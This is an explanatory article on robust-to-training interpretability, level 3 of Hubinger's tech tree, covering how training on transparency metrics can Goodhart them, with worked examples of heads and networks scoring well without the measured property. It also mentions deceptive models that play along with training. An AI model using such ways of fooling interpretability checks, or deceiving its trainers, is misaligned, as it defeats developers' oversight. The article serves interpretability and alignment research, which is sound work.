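# Interpretability tools that stay accurate when a model is trained on them: level 3 of Hubinger's 2022 tech tree

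## What it means for an interpretability tool to survive training

Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network do and how they work together to produce its output. The field exists because engineers do not write these systems line by line. *The Story So Far*, a lay introduction on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes large language models as "grown, not built". Researchers run data through a network until a working system emerges, and nobody quite knows how it works. But anyone who has the computer it runs on can look at every simulated neuron and connection. A transparency tool is any method that examines these neurons and connections and reports what the model contains or computes.

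Researchers mostly use interpretability tools to examine a model after training it. A more ambitious plan uses the tool's output during training to favour models with the internal property the developers want. The plan fails if training produces models that lack the property even though the tool reports it. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, lists eight levels of progress in understanding neural networks. Level 3, which he calls "best-case robust-to-training transparency", requires tools that stay accurate when used this way.

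### Loss, gradients and attention heads

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model did on some data. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one per cent.

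Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss, a number the developers define. For each weight, it calculates a slope, which is how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with fresh data many thousands of times. The slopes guide each step, without any plan for the finished model.

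Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a text, so they differ with each input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once the model is finished. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each token position has a list of activations that each layer updates in turn. Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a degree of attention to each earlier token, then adds a transformed version of the information at those positions to the current one. This can raise or lower the logits of particular next tokens, so the question "what does this head do?" can have a definite answer.

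### What level 3 asks for

By Hubinger's definition, a tool is robust to training if it continues to "give correct answers" even when developers train a model directly on its output. His example is a model that "cares about gold coins". Suppose a transparency tool detects this, and the developers add a loss term that penalises the model whenever the tool detects it, then train until the tool detects nothing. If the tool is robust, the model has stopped caring about gold coins. Otherwise, the model may care about them as much as before, in a form the tool misses.

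Level 3 extends this from one example to "most" best-case properties. At that level, developers can train a model until their tools show that it has such a property, and the model really does have it. Because level 3 requires this for "most" such properties, one metric that stayed accurate through one training run would be progress towards level 3 but would not reach it. Hubinger says he treats the levels as all-or-nothing only to keep the scheme concrete, and he expects people to solve parts of different levels in various orders.

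Hubinger also distinguishes robust-to-training transparency from the similar-sounding training-enforced transparency, which means rewarding a model during training for being as transparent as possible. Training-enforced transparency aims to make the tools work, whatever they then reveal. For instance, developers might train a network to keep each concept in its own neuron, so that a researcher could later check whether the model tracks gold coins. With robust-to-training transparency, developers can train the model towards a particular result from the tools, such as "no gold coins", and still trust that result.

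"Best-case" needs explaining too, because it has nothing to do with favourable circumstances. A best-case property concerns one part of the model that somebody has already picked out, such as a given attention head. A worst-case property concerns the model as a whole: does a certain thing exist in it anywhere? Hubinger puts the difference in terms of logical quantifiers, the phrases "for some" and "for every". The statement

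is_cat_detector(neuron_8_10)

names one neuron and has no quantifier, so it is best-case. The statement

∃n: neuron, is_cat_detector(n)

says that some neuron or other detects cats, and it is worst-case. The practical gap shows up when the answer is no. To establish that neuron 8_10 does not detect cats, a researcher studies neuron 8_10. To establish that no neuron does, she has to study all of them, and even then the network might detect cats through several neurons acting together. Some worst-case properties are harder still, Hubinger adds, because people would recognise them on sight but have no inputs that bring them out.

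One commenter under the post found the two names confusing and proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" interpretability. Those words fit the distinction better, but people still use Hubinger's names for the level.

### Why training breaks tools

The worry that a model could learn to fool an interpretability tool it is trained on is older than the 2022 tech tree. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger described the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. One use Olah saw for interpretability was to give a model feedback on how it reaches its output, through a loss penalty or a reward, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and his coauthors had already warned in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that this would mean optimising the model to look right in the researchers' own interface, which could "lead to the model fooling us".

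Training on a tool's score can make the tool inaccurate even if nobody intends to fool it. Suppose a researcher applies a tool to a hundred models trained in the ordinary way, checks its reports by slower methods, and finds that it was right every time. The tool may still be wrong at many other settings of the weights, but its score wasn't used in training those models, so nothing pushed them toward those settings. Once the score is in the loss, training pushes the weights toward settings that score well, which can include settings where the tool wrongly gives a good score.

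A little algebra shows the mechanism. Call a tool's report a transparency metric when it takes the form of a number. Developers who want the number high train on

total loss = task loss − λ × metric,

where λ sets how much the metric counts against the task. Suppose the property itself could also have a number, and write the metric as that number plus an error. A change to the weights that adds one unit of error then lowers the total loss by λ, and so does a change that adds one unit of the property. Nothing in the metric term favours the honest change. The task loss decides between them: if faking the property disturbs the model's predictions less than acquiring it would, the slope leads towards the fake. How often that is so depends on the metric and the task, and only experiments can settle it.

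Hubinger calls the result Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Here it means raising a measure's score without gaining the property it was meant to measure.

Hubinger considers gradient descent a comparatively easy adversary, "a dumb, local search process" whose small steps people might learn to follow. He grants that it has advantages, since it acts directly on the model's internals and training generally uses far more computation than running the finished model. He is more afraid of a deceptive model that understands its training well enough to play along with it. A tool that reaches level 3 may still fail against such a model.

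### Telling a real gain from a better score

Suppose developers add a metric to the loss, and it reaches their target by the end of training. The model may have gained the property the metric is meant to measure, or it may score well without having that property. It may also have reached the target by getting worse at its task, because the task required whatever the metric penalised.

The metric looks the same in all three cases, so developers can't use it alone to tell which one occurred. A loss of capability shows up in the task loss on fresh text, at least if the developers compare the model with one trained without the metric. But a real gain and a pure case of Goodharting can both produce a good metric and a good task loss. To distinguish them, developers need a held-out measure, which is a second test of the same property that was never part of the training loss. If the held-out measure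 rose along with the metric, the model probably has the property, but if only the metric rose, the model has probably learned to score well on it without gaining the property.

Agreement with a held-out measure shows only that a metric has probably survived training, because the two may share a blind spot and both be wrong. A second probe (a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations) may well share the first one's weaknesses if both learned from the same data. A different kind of test is safer. For example, if the metric is computed from a head's weights, researchers can switch the head off or feed it chosen inputs and record what happens to the logits. They also have to use the held-out measure sparingly. A team that trains fifty models and keeps the one with the best held-out score has begun to select on that score, which is a weaker form of the pressure that spoiled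 the original metric.

Best-case properties make this kind of checking feasible because they concern a known part of the model, which researchers can test. A claim that something is absent from the entire model doesn't identify a particular part to test.

### Where level 3 stands among the eight

Hubinger's levels differ in two ways. The first is how the tools are used, from reading a finished model, to following how training shaped it, to training on the tools' output. The second is how much the tools can cover.

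| | Reading a finished model | Following how training shaped it | Training on the tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identified part | Level 1 | Level 2 | **Level 3** |
| The whole model, if it is not deceptive | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | no separate level | Level 7 | Level 8 |

Hubinger leaves this gap deliberately because he suspects that the only way to read a deceptive model reliably is to understand how it came about, so he includes that task in level 7. He expects progress along the training axis to be easier than progress towards covering more of the model.

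In Hubinger's view, level 3 by itself "doesn't do that much" for alignment, because it can enforce only best-case properties and alignment is mostly a worst-case property. People need to know that no part of a model is dangerous, but level 3 can at most assure them that a particular part is safe. For example, training on a metric might remove an unwanted function from one attention head but rebuild it in a neighboring head. The tool would still meet level 3, because its output about the first head was correct.

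Level 3 is valuable mainly as a step towards higher levels. Hubinger guesses that it is part of the most achievable route to level 4, where developers can check properties of whole non-deceptive models. They could use robust tools to train a model to be transparent everywhere, which would make the whole model easier to check. He also calls level 3 "clearly a necessary step" towards level 6, where developers can train on whole-model properties as long as the model never becomes deceptive. At level 6, he would begin to think alignment solidly within reach. Level 3 might also help against deception indirectly, if developers could train away something that a model must have before it can deceive.

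The requirements for level 3 are more contentious. It clearly builds on level 1, the ability to understand a part of a model at all. Hubinger expects it to also require level 2, an understanding of how and why features develop during training. His leading example of level 2 work is Olsson and colleagues' discovery that essentially all transformer language models go through an abrupt change during training, when induction heads form. These are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, they predict "B". Hubinger argues that level 3 requires this kind of understanding of individual updates. If researchers know why gradient descent changed a parameter, they can see whether the change made the model more interpretable or "was just exploiting some flaw" in the tool.

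The commenter who disliked the names also doubted that understanding the training process would particularly help in making tools robust to training. They thought ordinary inspection "might help somewhat", but believed that robustness mostly requires a fundamentally different approach. One candidate was a theory that reliably connects structures inside a network to the things in the world that they represent. Another, more mathematical, was a set of definitions of goals, search and world models exact enough to hold up under training. Both approaches address Goodharting by defining the property better, which leaves less room for error between the property and the metric, and neither depends on observing gradient descent. The commenter was also somewhat sceptical that robust tools would be useful as an alignment strategy at all.

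Hubinger's reply did not take up the argument. He said he would be very happy if the post provoked responses of this kind, and encouraged others to draw their own tech trees. He had already predicted in the post that his version would turn out wrong in various ways. His stated reason seems weaker than the dependency he draws from it. He argues that understanding the updates is the *best* way to prevent Goodharting, but a tool might survive training without anyone following a single update, and a held-out measure might confirm afterwards that it had. That would cover only the runs researchers had checked. To expect the tool to stay accurate in the next run, with a larger model or a higher λ, they would need some explanation of why it stayed accurate in this one. Understanding the updates is one way to get that explanation, and a precise enough definition of the property might be another.

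Another commenter suggested that researchers could probably reach level 6 very quickly for small image classifiers, but that it is unclear how much this would help with language models or whatever designs replace them. The same doubt applies to evidence about level 3, because a metric that survives training in a small network may not survive it in a large one.

In 2022 Hubinger judged progress on level 3 to be "essentially nonexistent", which he attributed largely to real progress on level 2 only just emerging. He thought some useful studies would be easy to do. The simplest was to add various transparency metrics to the loss and observe what happened, which would probably be Goodharting. He suggested training a small model to have only copying heads, according to one particular metric, and then checking whether those heads really did nothing but copy. A harder goal was to use a metric to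 definitively remove a feature that every model otherwise develops.

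## Training a model to have only copying heads

Copying heads are attention heads that make the token they attend to more likely as the next token. Researchers detect them with a number calculated from each head's weights. This number is the metric in the copying-head experiment, which Hubinger proposed in a footnote to *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He wanted to know whether the trained model would learn to "get by just via copying somehow" or find ways around the metric to do other things.

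As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a run. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, calculated the same number for some tiny models, but only after training them. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) offers a theory of how "copy heads" emerge, but it uses the name for heads that attend to the previous token, and its model learns to copy because copying is the task. Still, the metric's mathematics is enough to predict some ways training could spoil it.

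### The OV circuit

An attention head has two sets of weights. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit determines how much the head attends to each earlier token, and the OV ("output" and "value") circuit determines how an attended token affects the prediction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out this division for small attention-only models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Since the OV circuit doesn't depend on where the head attends, researchers can study it without running the model on any text.

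To calculate it, follow one token through the head. The embedding matrix W_E turns the token into a list of numbers, typically 768 of them in these models. The value matrix W_V reduces the list to 64 numbers and the output matrix W_O expands it to 768 again. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the result into a change to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the four matrices gives

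M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.

M has a column for every token the head might read and a row for every token the model might predict. The column for "Paris" shows how the head would change each logit if it attended only to "Paris". The diagonal entries show each token's effect on its own logit, so a copying head should have large positive numbers there.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues examined the largest ones in their one-layer models and found a great deal of copying, but also some other behaviour. For example, if "Israel" appears early in a text and the current token is "K", a head can raise the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". A head that strictly copies can't do this unless "nes" is already in the text. Nobody can read billions of entries for every head at every training step, so a loss has to use a summary of M.

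### The eigenvalue score

An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers v, one per token, that M simply multiplies by a number e, called the eigenvalue, so that Mv = ev. In an OV circuit, an eigenvector is a weighted mix of tokens, for example with positive weights on plural nouns and negative weights on singular ones. If its eigenvalue is positive, feeding that mix to the head raises the logits in the same mix, which is a loose kind of copying. If it is negative, the head pushes the logits the opposite way. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which means that M partly turns one mix into another. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel when added.

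The eigenvalue score combines them:

s = (e₁ + e₂ + …) / (|e₁| + |e₂| + …)

The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so heads start training with scores near zero.

In a one-layer model with twelve heads, Elhage and colleagues found that ten had strongly positive eigenvalues and seemed to be copying heads. Reading the matrices by hand suggested the same. But they warned that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, because a matrix that has them may copy only "on average", with some tokens still lowering their own logits.

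They were also unsure what should count as copying. In slightly larger models they often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Anyone running Hubinger's experiment would have to decide beforehand whether such a head qualifies, because otherwise they could call almost any result a success or a failure.

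### Putting the score in the loss

A possible loss for the experiment is

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × sum over heads of (1 − s),

where cross-entropy is the ordinary next-token loss and λ again sets how much the metric counts. Each head adds nothing to the penalty if its score is 1 and adds 2λ if its score is −1.

Calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix with 50,000 rows at every step would be far too slow, but there is a shortcut. Write A for W_U W_O and B for W_V W_E, so that M = AB. If ABv = ev and e isn't zero, multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = e(Bv), so e is also an eigenvalue of BA. This means that the much smaller matrix

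W_V W_E W_U W_O

has the same nonzero eigenvalues as M. It has only 64 rows and 64 columns, and Elhage and colleagues recommend using it for this reason.

The score ignores the size of M, which makes it an awkward training target. If training shrinks a head's output to a thousandth of its original size, s stays the same. A head can therefore reach a perfect score while contributing almost nothing to the predictions.

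A one-layer model of ordinary text might not be a demanding test, since most of its heads seem to copy anyway. A task on which copying alone does badly would be more revealing. Adhikari's models were given two names, followed by a repeat of one of them, and had to give the other. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and after "John Mary John" it is "Mary".

A one-layer model with a single head learned to copy and gave each name a probability of about one half. A single head that strictly copies can't do better unless the model has a built-in preference for certain names. It must attend more to the first name than to the second to answer the first prompt, and do the opposite to answer the second. But both prompts begin with the same two names, and in a one-layer model the third name can't change the balance of attention between them.

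With two heads, the model solved the puzzle every time. One was a copying head. In the other, half the eigenvalues were positive and half had negative real parts, which Adhikari interprets as partly subtracting the wrong name. The copying penalty would discourage the second head. The vocabulary has only eight tokens, so researchers could print all 64 entries of M and see how the head changed. It isn't known whether two heads with perfect copying scores could still solve the puzzle.

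### Two ways to score well without copying

Consider an invented head in a model with only two tokens, A and B:

| | Head reads A | Head reads B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the logit of A | −1 | 1 |
| Change to the logit of B | 1 | −1 |

This head always favours the token it did not read. Its eigenvalues are 0 and −2, so s = −1, which correctly classifies it as not copying.

Now add 10 to every entry:

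| | Head reads A | Head reads B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the logit of A | 9 | 11 |
| Change to the logit of B | 11 | 9 |

The predictions stay the same, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and both logits have gone up by 10. But the eigenvalues are now 20 and −2, so s = 18/22, or about 0.82. The score makes the head look like a copying head, even though it still does the opposite of copying. Adding 100 instead of 10 would raise the score to 0.98.

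With a real vocabulary, the trick would work with an even smaller change. If the columns of M average zero and there are 50,000 tokens, adding 0.01 to every entry creates an eigenvalue of 500. Training could also exploit the flaw in many heads at once. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, adding the same list of numbers to every row of W_U shifts all the logits equally on any text, so it never changes a prediction. But it does change M for every head, and in a small model there will almost always be some list that moves all the scores towards 1. Moving in that direction lowers the penalty without changing the task loss, so gradient descent would tend to go that way. Goodharting therefore seems likely if developers train on the raw score.

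Subtracting each column's average from its entries easily fixes this flaw. It turns the second table back into the first, and the score returns to −1. In a full-sized model, developers can get the same result by subtracting the column averages from W_U before calculating the small matrix.

That doesn't solve the problem Elhage and colleagues warned about, as another invented head shows:

| | Head reads A | Head reads B |
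|---|---|---|
| Change to the logit of A | 3 | 2 |
| Change to the logit of B | −3 | −2 |

Both columns already average zero. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so s = 1, a perfect score. Yet the head makes A more likely whichever token it reads, and reading B makes B less likely.

The score is detecting a small amount of real copying here, since the head favours A slightly more after reading A than after reading B. Subtracting each row's average as well would leave 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, which is a true copying matrix. But the head's fixed preference for A is five times as large as the copying, and the score doesn't reflect it at all. More generally, s can show that a head does some copying without showing how much else it does. Training could therefore also raise the score by adding a little copying to a head and leaving its other behaviour unchanged.

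### Where the other work could go

Training might also produce heads that really do copy, with the rest of the work moved elsewhere in the model. Research by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggests that this is plausible. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, they trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets and found that ordinary training could reach very different solutions even when they severely constrained the model's design. They concluded that inspecting single heads or weight matrices can be misleading.

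The model could compensate partly through its attention patterns. A strict copying head can only promote tokens that are already in the text, but its QK circuit still determines which ones, and the penalty doesn't apply to the QK circuit. If the model compensates by selecting better tokens to copy, a fair answer to Hubinger's first question would be that it gets by through copying.

Every transformer also has a direct path from W_E to W_U that skips the heads. It can learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a one-layer attention-only model, this path is the only part outside the heads that could make non-copying predictions, and it can't use earlier tokens. A model with strict copying heads would probably be unable to make predictions like "Knesset" and would have a somewhat higher loss.

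In a model with two or more layers, two heads could each pass the test but together do the opposite of copying. When one head reads another's output and passes it on, the pair acts as what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, with its own OV circuit. This circuit contains the product of the two heads' matrices, and the eigenvalues of a product can be all negative even when those of both matrices are all positive.

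Most language models also have MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers, and M does not include them. This omission matters even in ordinary models, some of which have successor heads that respond to "Monday" by promoting "Tuesday". According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), this behaviour appears in an "effective" OV circuit that starts from the output of the first MLP layer instead of the raw embedding. Under the copying penalty, an MLP layer might learn to swap one token's representation for another's, so that a head that seems to copy the first token promotes the second.

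Restricting a larger model to copying heads could also worsen its predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The head mainly prevents bad copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and this head lowers its logit. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most when attending to that token. The head reduces the model's overall loss, so a model with only copying heads would have to prevent bad copying some other way or make worse predictions.

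### Copying heads can do complicated things honestly

Complicated behaviour in the trained model wouldn't prove that it had cheated the metric, because induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, are copying heads. Their sophistication is in where they attend. An earlier head marks each position with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to attend to the token that followed the current token's last appearance, which it then copies. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, all the induction heads had very positive eigenvalues in their OV circuits. They worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

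*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports heads in larger models that pass the same test on random sequences and also match patterns loosely. Some help with translation by finding the corresponding word in another language and making the model more likely to output a translation of what follows it. A model trained to have only copying heads might keep much of this ability.

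The score is less informative about the earlier head in the pair. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in a comment published with that paper that the earlier head copies its information into a separate part of the activations, where the induction head reads it. M measures only the earlier head's direct effect on the logits, which may be tiny. Because the score ignores size, the penalty would reshape this minor effect, and we would learn little about the head's main function.

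### Checking whether the heads really copy

Researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the penalty, preferably several of each, and compare them on held-out measures of copying.

They could start with the diagonal of M and check how often a token's own entry is the largest in its column, or among the ten largest to allow for variants such as a capitalised form. This is better than summing the diagonal, because that sum always equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which is already part of the metric. Adding a constant to a column doesn't change the ranking of its entries, so the test catches the first invented head. It also catches the second, which passes for A but fails for B.

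Olsson and colleagues measured copying by running the model instead of analysing its weights. They gave it 25 random tokens, calculated each head's direct effect on the logits, and subtracted the average so that a uniform rise wouldn't count. They then calculated what share of the remaining increases went to the token the head was attending to, and rescaled that share to run from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, this measure correlated well with the eigenvalue score. But nobody had trained those models on the eigenvalue score, and Hubinger's experiment would test whether the correlation holds in a model that has been trained on it.

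If s rises but the other measures don't, training has exploited the metric. If they all rise, the heads probably do copy, at least directly. A much higher loss on fresh text would then mean that the model needed its non-copying heads and failed to replace them. If the loss hardly changes, the model may have learned to rely on copying alone, or it may have moved what the non-copying heads did elsewhere in the model.

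Ablation, which means removing part of a model and measuring the effect, can help tell these apart. Elhage and colleagues devised a way to remove virtual attention heads while keeping every attention pattern fixed, and found that these heads contributed little in an ordinary two-layer model. If they contributed much more in the penalised model, that would suggest the penalty had shifted computation into combinations of heads. Olsson and colleagues removed single heads, either with later attention patterns fixed or with everything free to change. A head that matters only in the second case mainly works by influencing where other heads attend.

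Removing a head can also show whether it gets a perfect score by doing nothing, though a small effect doesn't prove that the head does nothing. When McDougall and colleagues removed heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small, later heads partly made up for the loss. The copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this repair, because they no longer had anything to suppress. To rule out repair, researchers can measure the head's direct effect on the logits, which excludes any change in later layers.

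## Removing a feature that models normally learn

The harder goal in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* is to train on a metric in a way that "definitively removes" a convergent feature, one that every model otherwise develops, such as induction heads. If models trained on the metric lack the feature, the metric is probably responsible, because all ordinary models have that feature.

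To show "definitively" that a feature is gone, researchers need to confirm a low score on the metric with held-out measures. They also need to know what happened to the ability the feature supported. If the model has lost that ability, the removal is probably real. If the ability survives, they have to show that the model now does the job in a different way, because otherwise training may have rebuilt the feature in a form the metric misses. Absence from the whole model is a worst-case property, which level 3 doesn't guarantee, but if the feature normally sits in single heads or neurons, researchers can at least check all of them.

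Several experiments bear on this goal, although their designers had other questions in mind.

### Penalising attention to grammatical neighbours

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a Google language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. If "nests" is hidden in "the bird builds ugly nests", the most useful clues are "builds" and "ugly", the words grammatically tied to it. In ordinary BERT models, certain attention heads learn to specialise in these ties. One might link nouns to their adjectives, and another verbs to their objects.

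This structure appears abruptly and at a consistent point in training. It developed in all three of the researchers' ordinary runs and in five publicly released BERT runs with saved checkpoints, so it is a reasonable candidate for a convergent feature.

To control it, they trained on

total loss = masked-word loss + λ × sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words.

An automatic parser supplied the pairs of grammatical neighbours. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest in the other direction. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. Because γ uses the maximum over all heads, moving the pattern from one head to another doesn't avoid the penalty.

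The researchers tracked the structure with a parse score called UAS ("unlabeled attachment score"). For each word, a head's predicted grammatical partner is the word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction. They picked the best head for each type of grammatical relation and calculated the share of correct predictions on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents. The penalty kept UAS from rising as it normally does. But UAS is a poor held-out measure because it's computed from the same attention weights as γ. It can detect a head that still favours grammatical neighbours by a small margin, but not grammar stored outside attention.

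BLiMP is a better check because it tests behaviour. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and the model is right if it finds the acceptable sentence more probable. The researchers also used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks on which they trained each model a little further. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three random seeds were:

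| Training | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

### Did BERT lose its grammar or move it?

The fall in BLiMP from 0.74 to 0.67 suggests that the suppressed models lost some grammatical ability. They also had a higher loss and a lower GLUE score, but general decline is a less likely explanation for the BLiMP result because the promoted models did far worse on loss and GLUE and still matched the ordinary models on BLiMP.

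The timing also suggests that the suppressed models really lost the structure. In ordinary runs, grammatical ability jumps shortly after the attention structure forms, but the suppressed models showed no clear jump in either. When Chen and colleagues switched off the penalty after a long period of suppression, the usual spike in UAS never came. If the models had kept the same structure in another form, we might expect it to return to the attention weights once the penalty was gone. Instead, they seem to have learned another strategy, which the researchers think relies more on the wider context than on nearby grammar.

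But the suppressed models still had much of the ordinary models' grammatical ability. Guessing would score 0.5 on BLiMP. The ordinary models scored 0.24 above that and the suppressed models 0.17, or about 70% as much. Some of the suppressed models' advantage over guessing may come from having learned which words tend to occur together. Still, the researchers conclude that the model "eventually discovers alternative ways to represent" some of the capabilities that depended on the structure.

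For example, one head could copy information about "ugly" to an unrelated word, and a head in a later layer could carry it from there to "nests". Neither step links grammatical neighbours, so neither adds to the penalty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights may not show where information flows. Other routes may exist even in models that were not trained to avoid the usual one. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) disrupted heads that attend from verbs to their subjects and found that syntactic information was still available through other pathways.

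So the penalty probably removed the attention pattern and some of the model's knowledge of grammar, while the rest of that knowledge stayed in a form that neither γ nor UAS measures. This could be tested by training a probe to recover each sentence's grammatical structure from the model's activations. If the probe worked as well on the suppressed models as on ordinary ones, the suppressed models would still contain the grammatical information, even if they used it less effectively.

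Rewarding the structure didn't improve grammar. A developer who used γ as a measure of grammatical skill and trained to increase it would have gotten the same BLiMP score and a much worse model. UAS also didn't correlate with BLiMP across 25 public BERT runs that differed only in their random seeds. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure may only need to reach some threshold for the model to learn the grammar. In that case, the metric can be used to detect that something important is missing, but it is a poor measure of how good a model's grammar is.

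Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps doesn't count as removing it, because it came back, earlier and more strongly than usual. That run's small advantage in loss also stopped being significant with longer training.

### Checking whether neurons hid a feature

An older experiment on image classifiers included a direct test for hiding. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied class selectivity, the tendency of individual neurons to respond to one class of image much more than to others. Networks normally develop this on their own, and researchers often use it to explain what a neuron does. The selectivity index of a neuron is

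SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. (The actual formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The index is 1 for a neuron that responds only to cats and 0 for one that responds equally to everything.

They trained on

total loss = classification loss − α × average SI,

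so a negative α suppresses selectivity and a positive α promotes it, the reverse of the sign convention for BERT. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

In ResNet18, trained on a dataset of small images, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In the smaller ResNet20, the penalty could reduce selectivity nearly to zero while lowering accuracy by about two percentage points. Promoting selectivity hurt accuracy in every network, and in ResNet18 the strongest setting lowered it to about 25%.

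A network could easily cheat this index. Imagine one neuron that responds with 1 to cats and 0 to dogs, and another that does the opposite. Both have an SI of 1. Now mix them:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Neuron B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each neuron's SI is now only 0.2. But 3A − 2B is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, so the next layer can still recover the perfectly selective signal with a weighted sum.

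Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only mixed the neurons by comparing networks with a similarity measure that ignores rotations and other reversible linear mixing. If it had, a penalised network should have been about as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. It was significantly less similar to the ordinary network at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18. This shows that the penalty changed the networks' representations by more than linear mixing, but not that the change was a loss of selectivity.

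In the other test, the researchers addressed that directly by searching for the linear combination of neurons with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The networks still had to predict the class, so they had to retain information about classes somewhere. The researchers had exempted the output layer from the penalty for the same reason.

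This is probably the nearest published result to Hubinger's goal, and it appeared two years before he stated it. The researchers trained on a metric, greatly reduced something that networks normally develop, and checked whether it had moved into linear combinations of neurons, the most obvious place for it to remain. But they chose an easy target, because class selectivity in single neurons is almost the same thing as the index that measures it. Apart from mixing selectivity across neurons, a network had few ways to lower the index without losing selectivity. It would have many more ways to lower a metric for something like grammar without losing the grammar. The researchers also didn't check nonlinear combinations, where a network could in principle keep selectivity.

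### Penalising the induction pattern

The clearest example of training defeating an attention metric is in an appendix to *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues wanted to see which abilities language models would still develop without induction heads, so they first tried penalising the attention pattern that identifies these heads. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to B. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to such positions, and they added the mean score across all heads to the loss.

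They tried calculating the score on sequences of random tokens, repeated once. The model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept both the pattern and the copying in natural text. When they then calculated the score on the training text, it fell on both natural and random text, but the model could still repeat random sequences.

The attention patterns showed how the model could still copy despite its low score. In a text such as "A B C … A", the model attended to C, one position too late for the score to count, and obtained B from there. Earlier heads had presumably passed information about A and B forward to that position. This happened at both penalty strengths for which the researchers report copying accuracy. The random-repetition test was a good held-out measure because it required copying and didn't depend on where the model attended. Without it, the low score would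 have suggested that training had removed the feature.

Şahin and colleagues also tried randomly resetting any head whose score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past updates for those heads, training got stuck. The model kept relearning to copy as long as copying helped it predict the training data.

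*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) applied the grammatical penalty from the BERT experiment to small GPT-2 models during pretraining, and used another penalty to suppress induction heads. It tested whether the models would remain better at predicting human reading behaviour. The induction penalty used synthetic data, like the version that failed to affect natural text for Şahin and colleagues, so a low score on that data wouldn't be enough to show that the models had stopped copying.

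### Changing what training rewards

Şahin and colleagues eventually left the metric out of the loss and instead changed which predictions counted toward it. Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. If "public static void" appears twice in a piece of code, Hapax ignores the loss on the second "static" and "void" but not on the second "public". The ignored tokens stay in the input, so the model can still use them to predict later ones. In a billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, this removed 31.7% of them from the loss.

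On the remaining tokens, an induction head would always copy the wrong continuation, because a correct copy would have completed a repeated pair. Hapax therefore discourages copying, whatever attention pattern produces it. Attending one position later, which helped the model under the penalty, wouldn't help it here.

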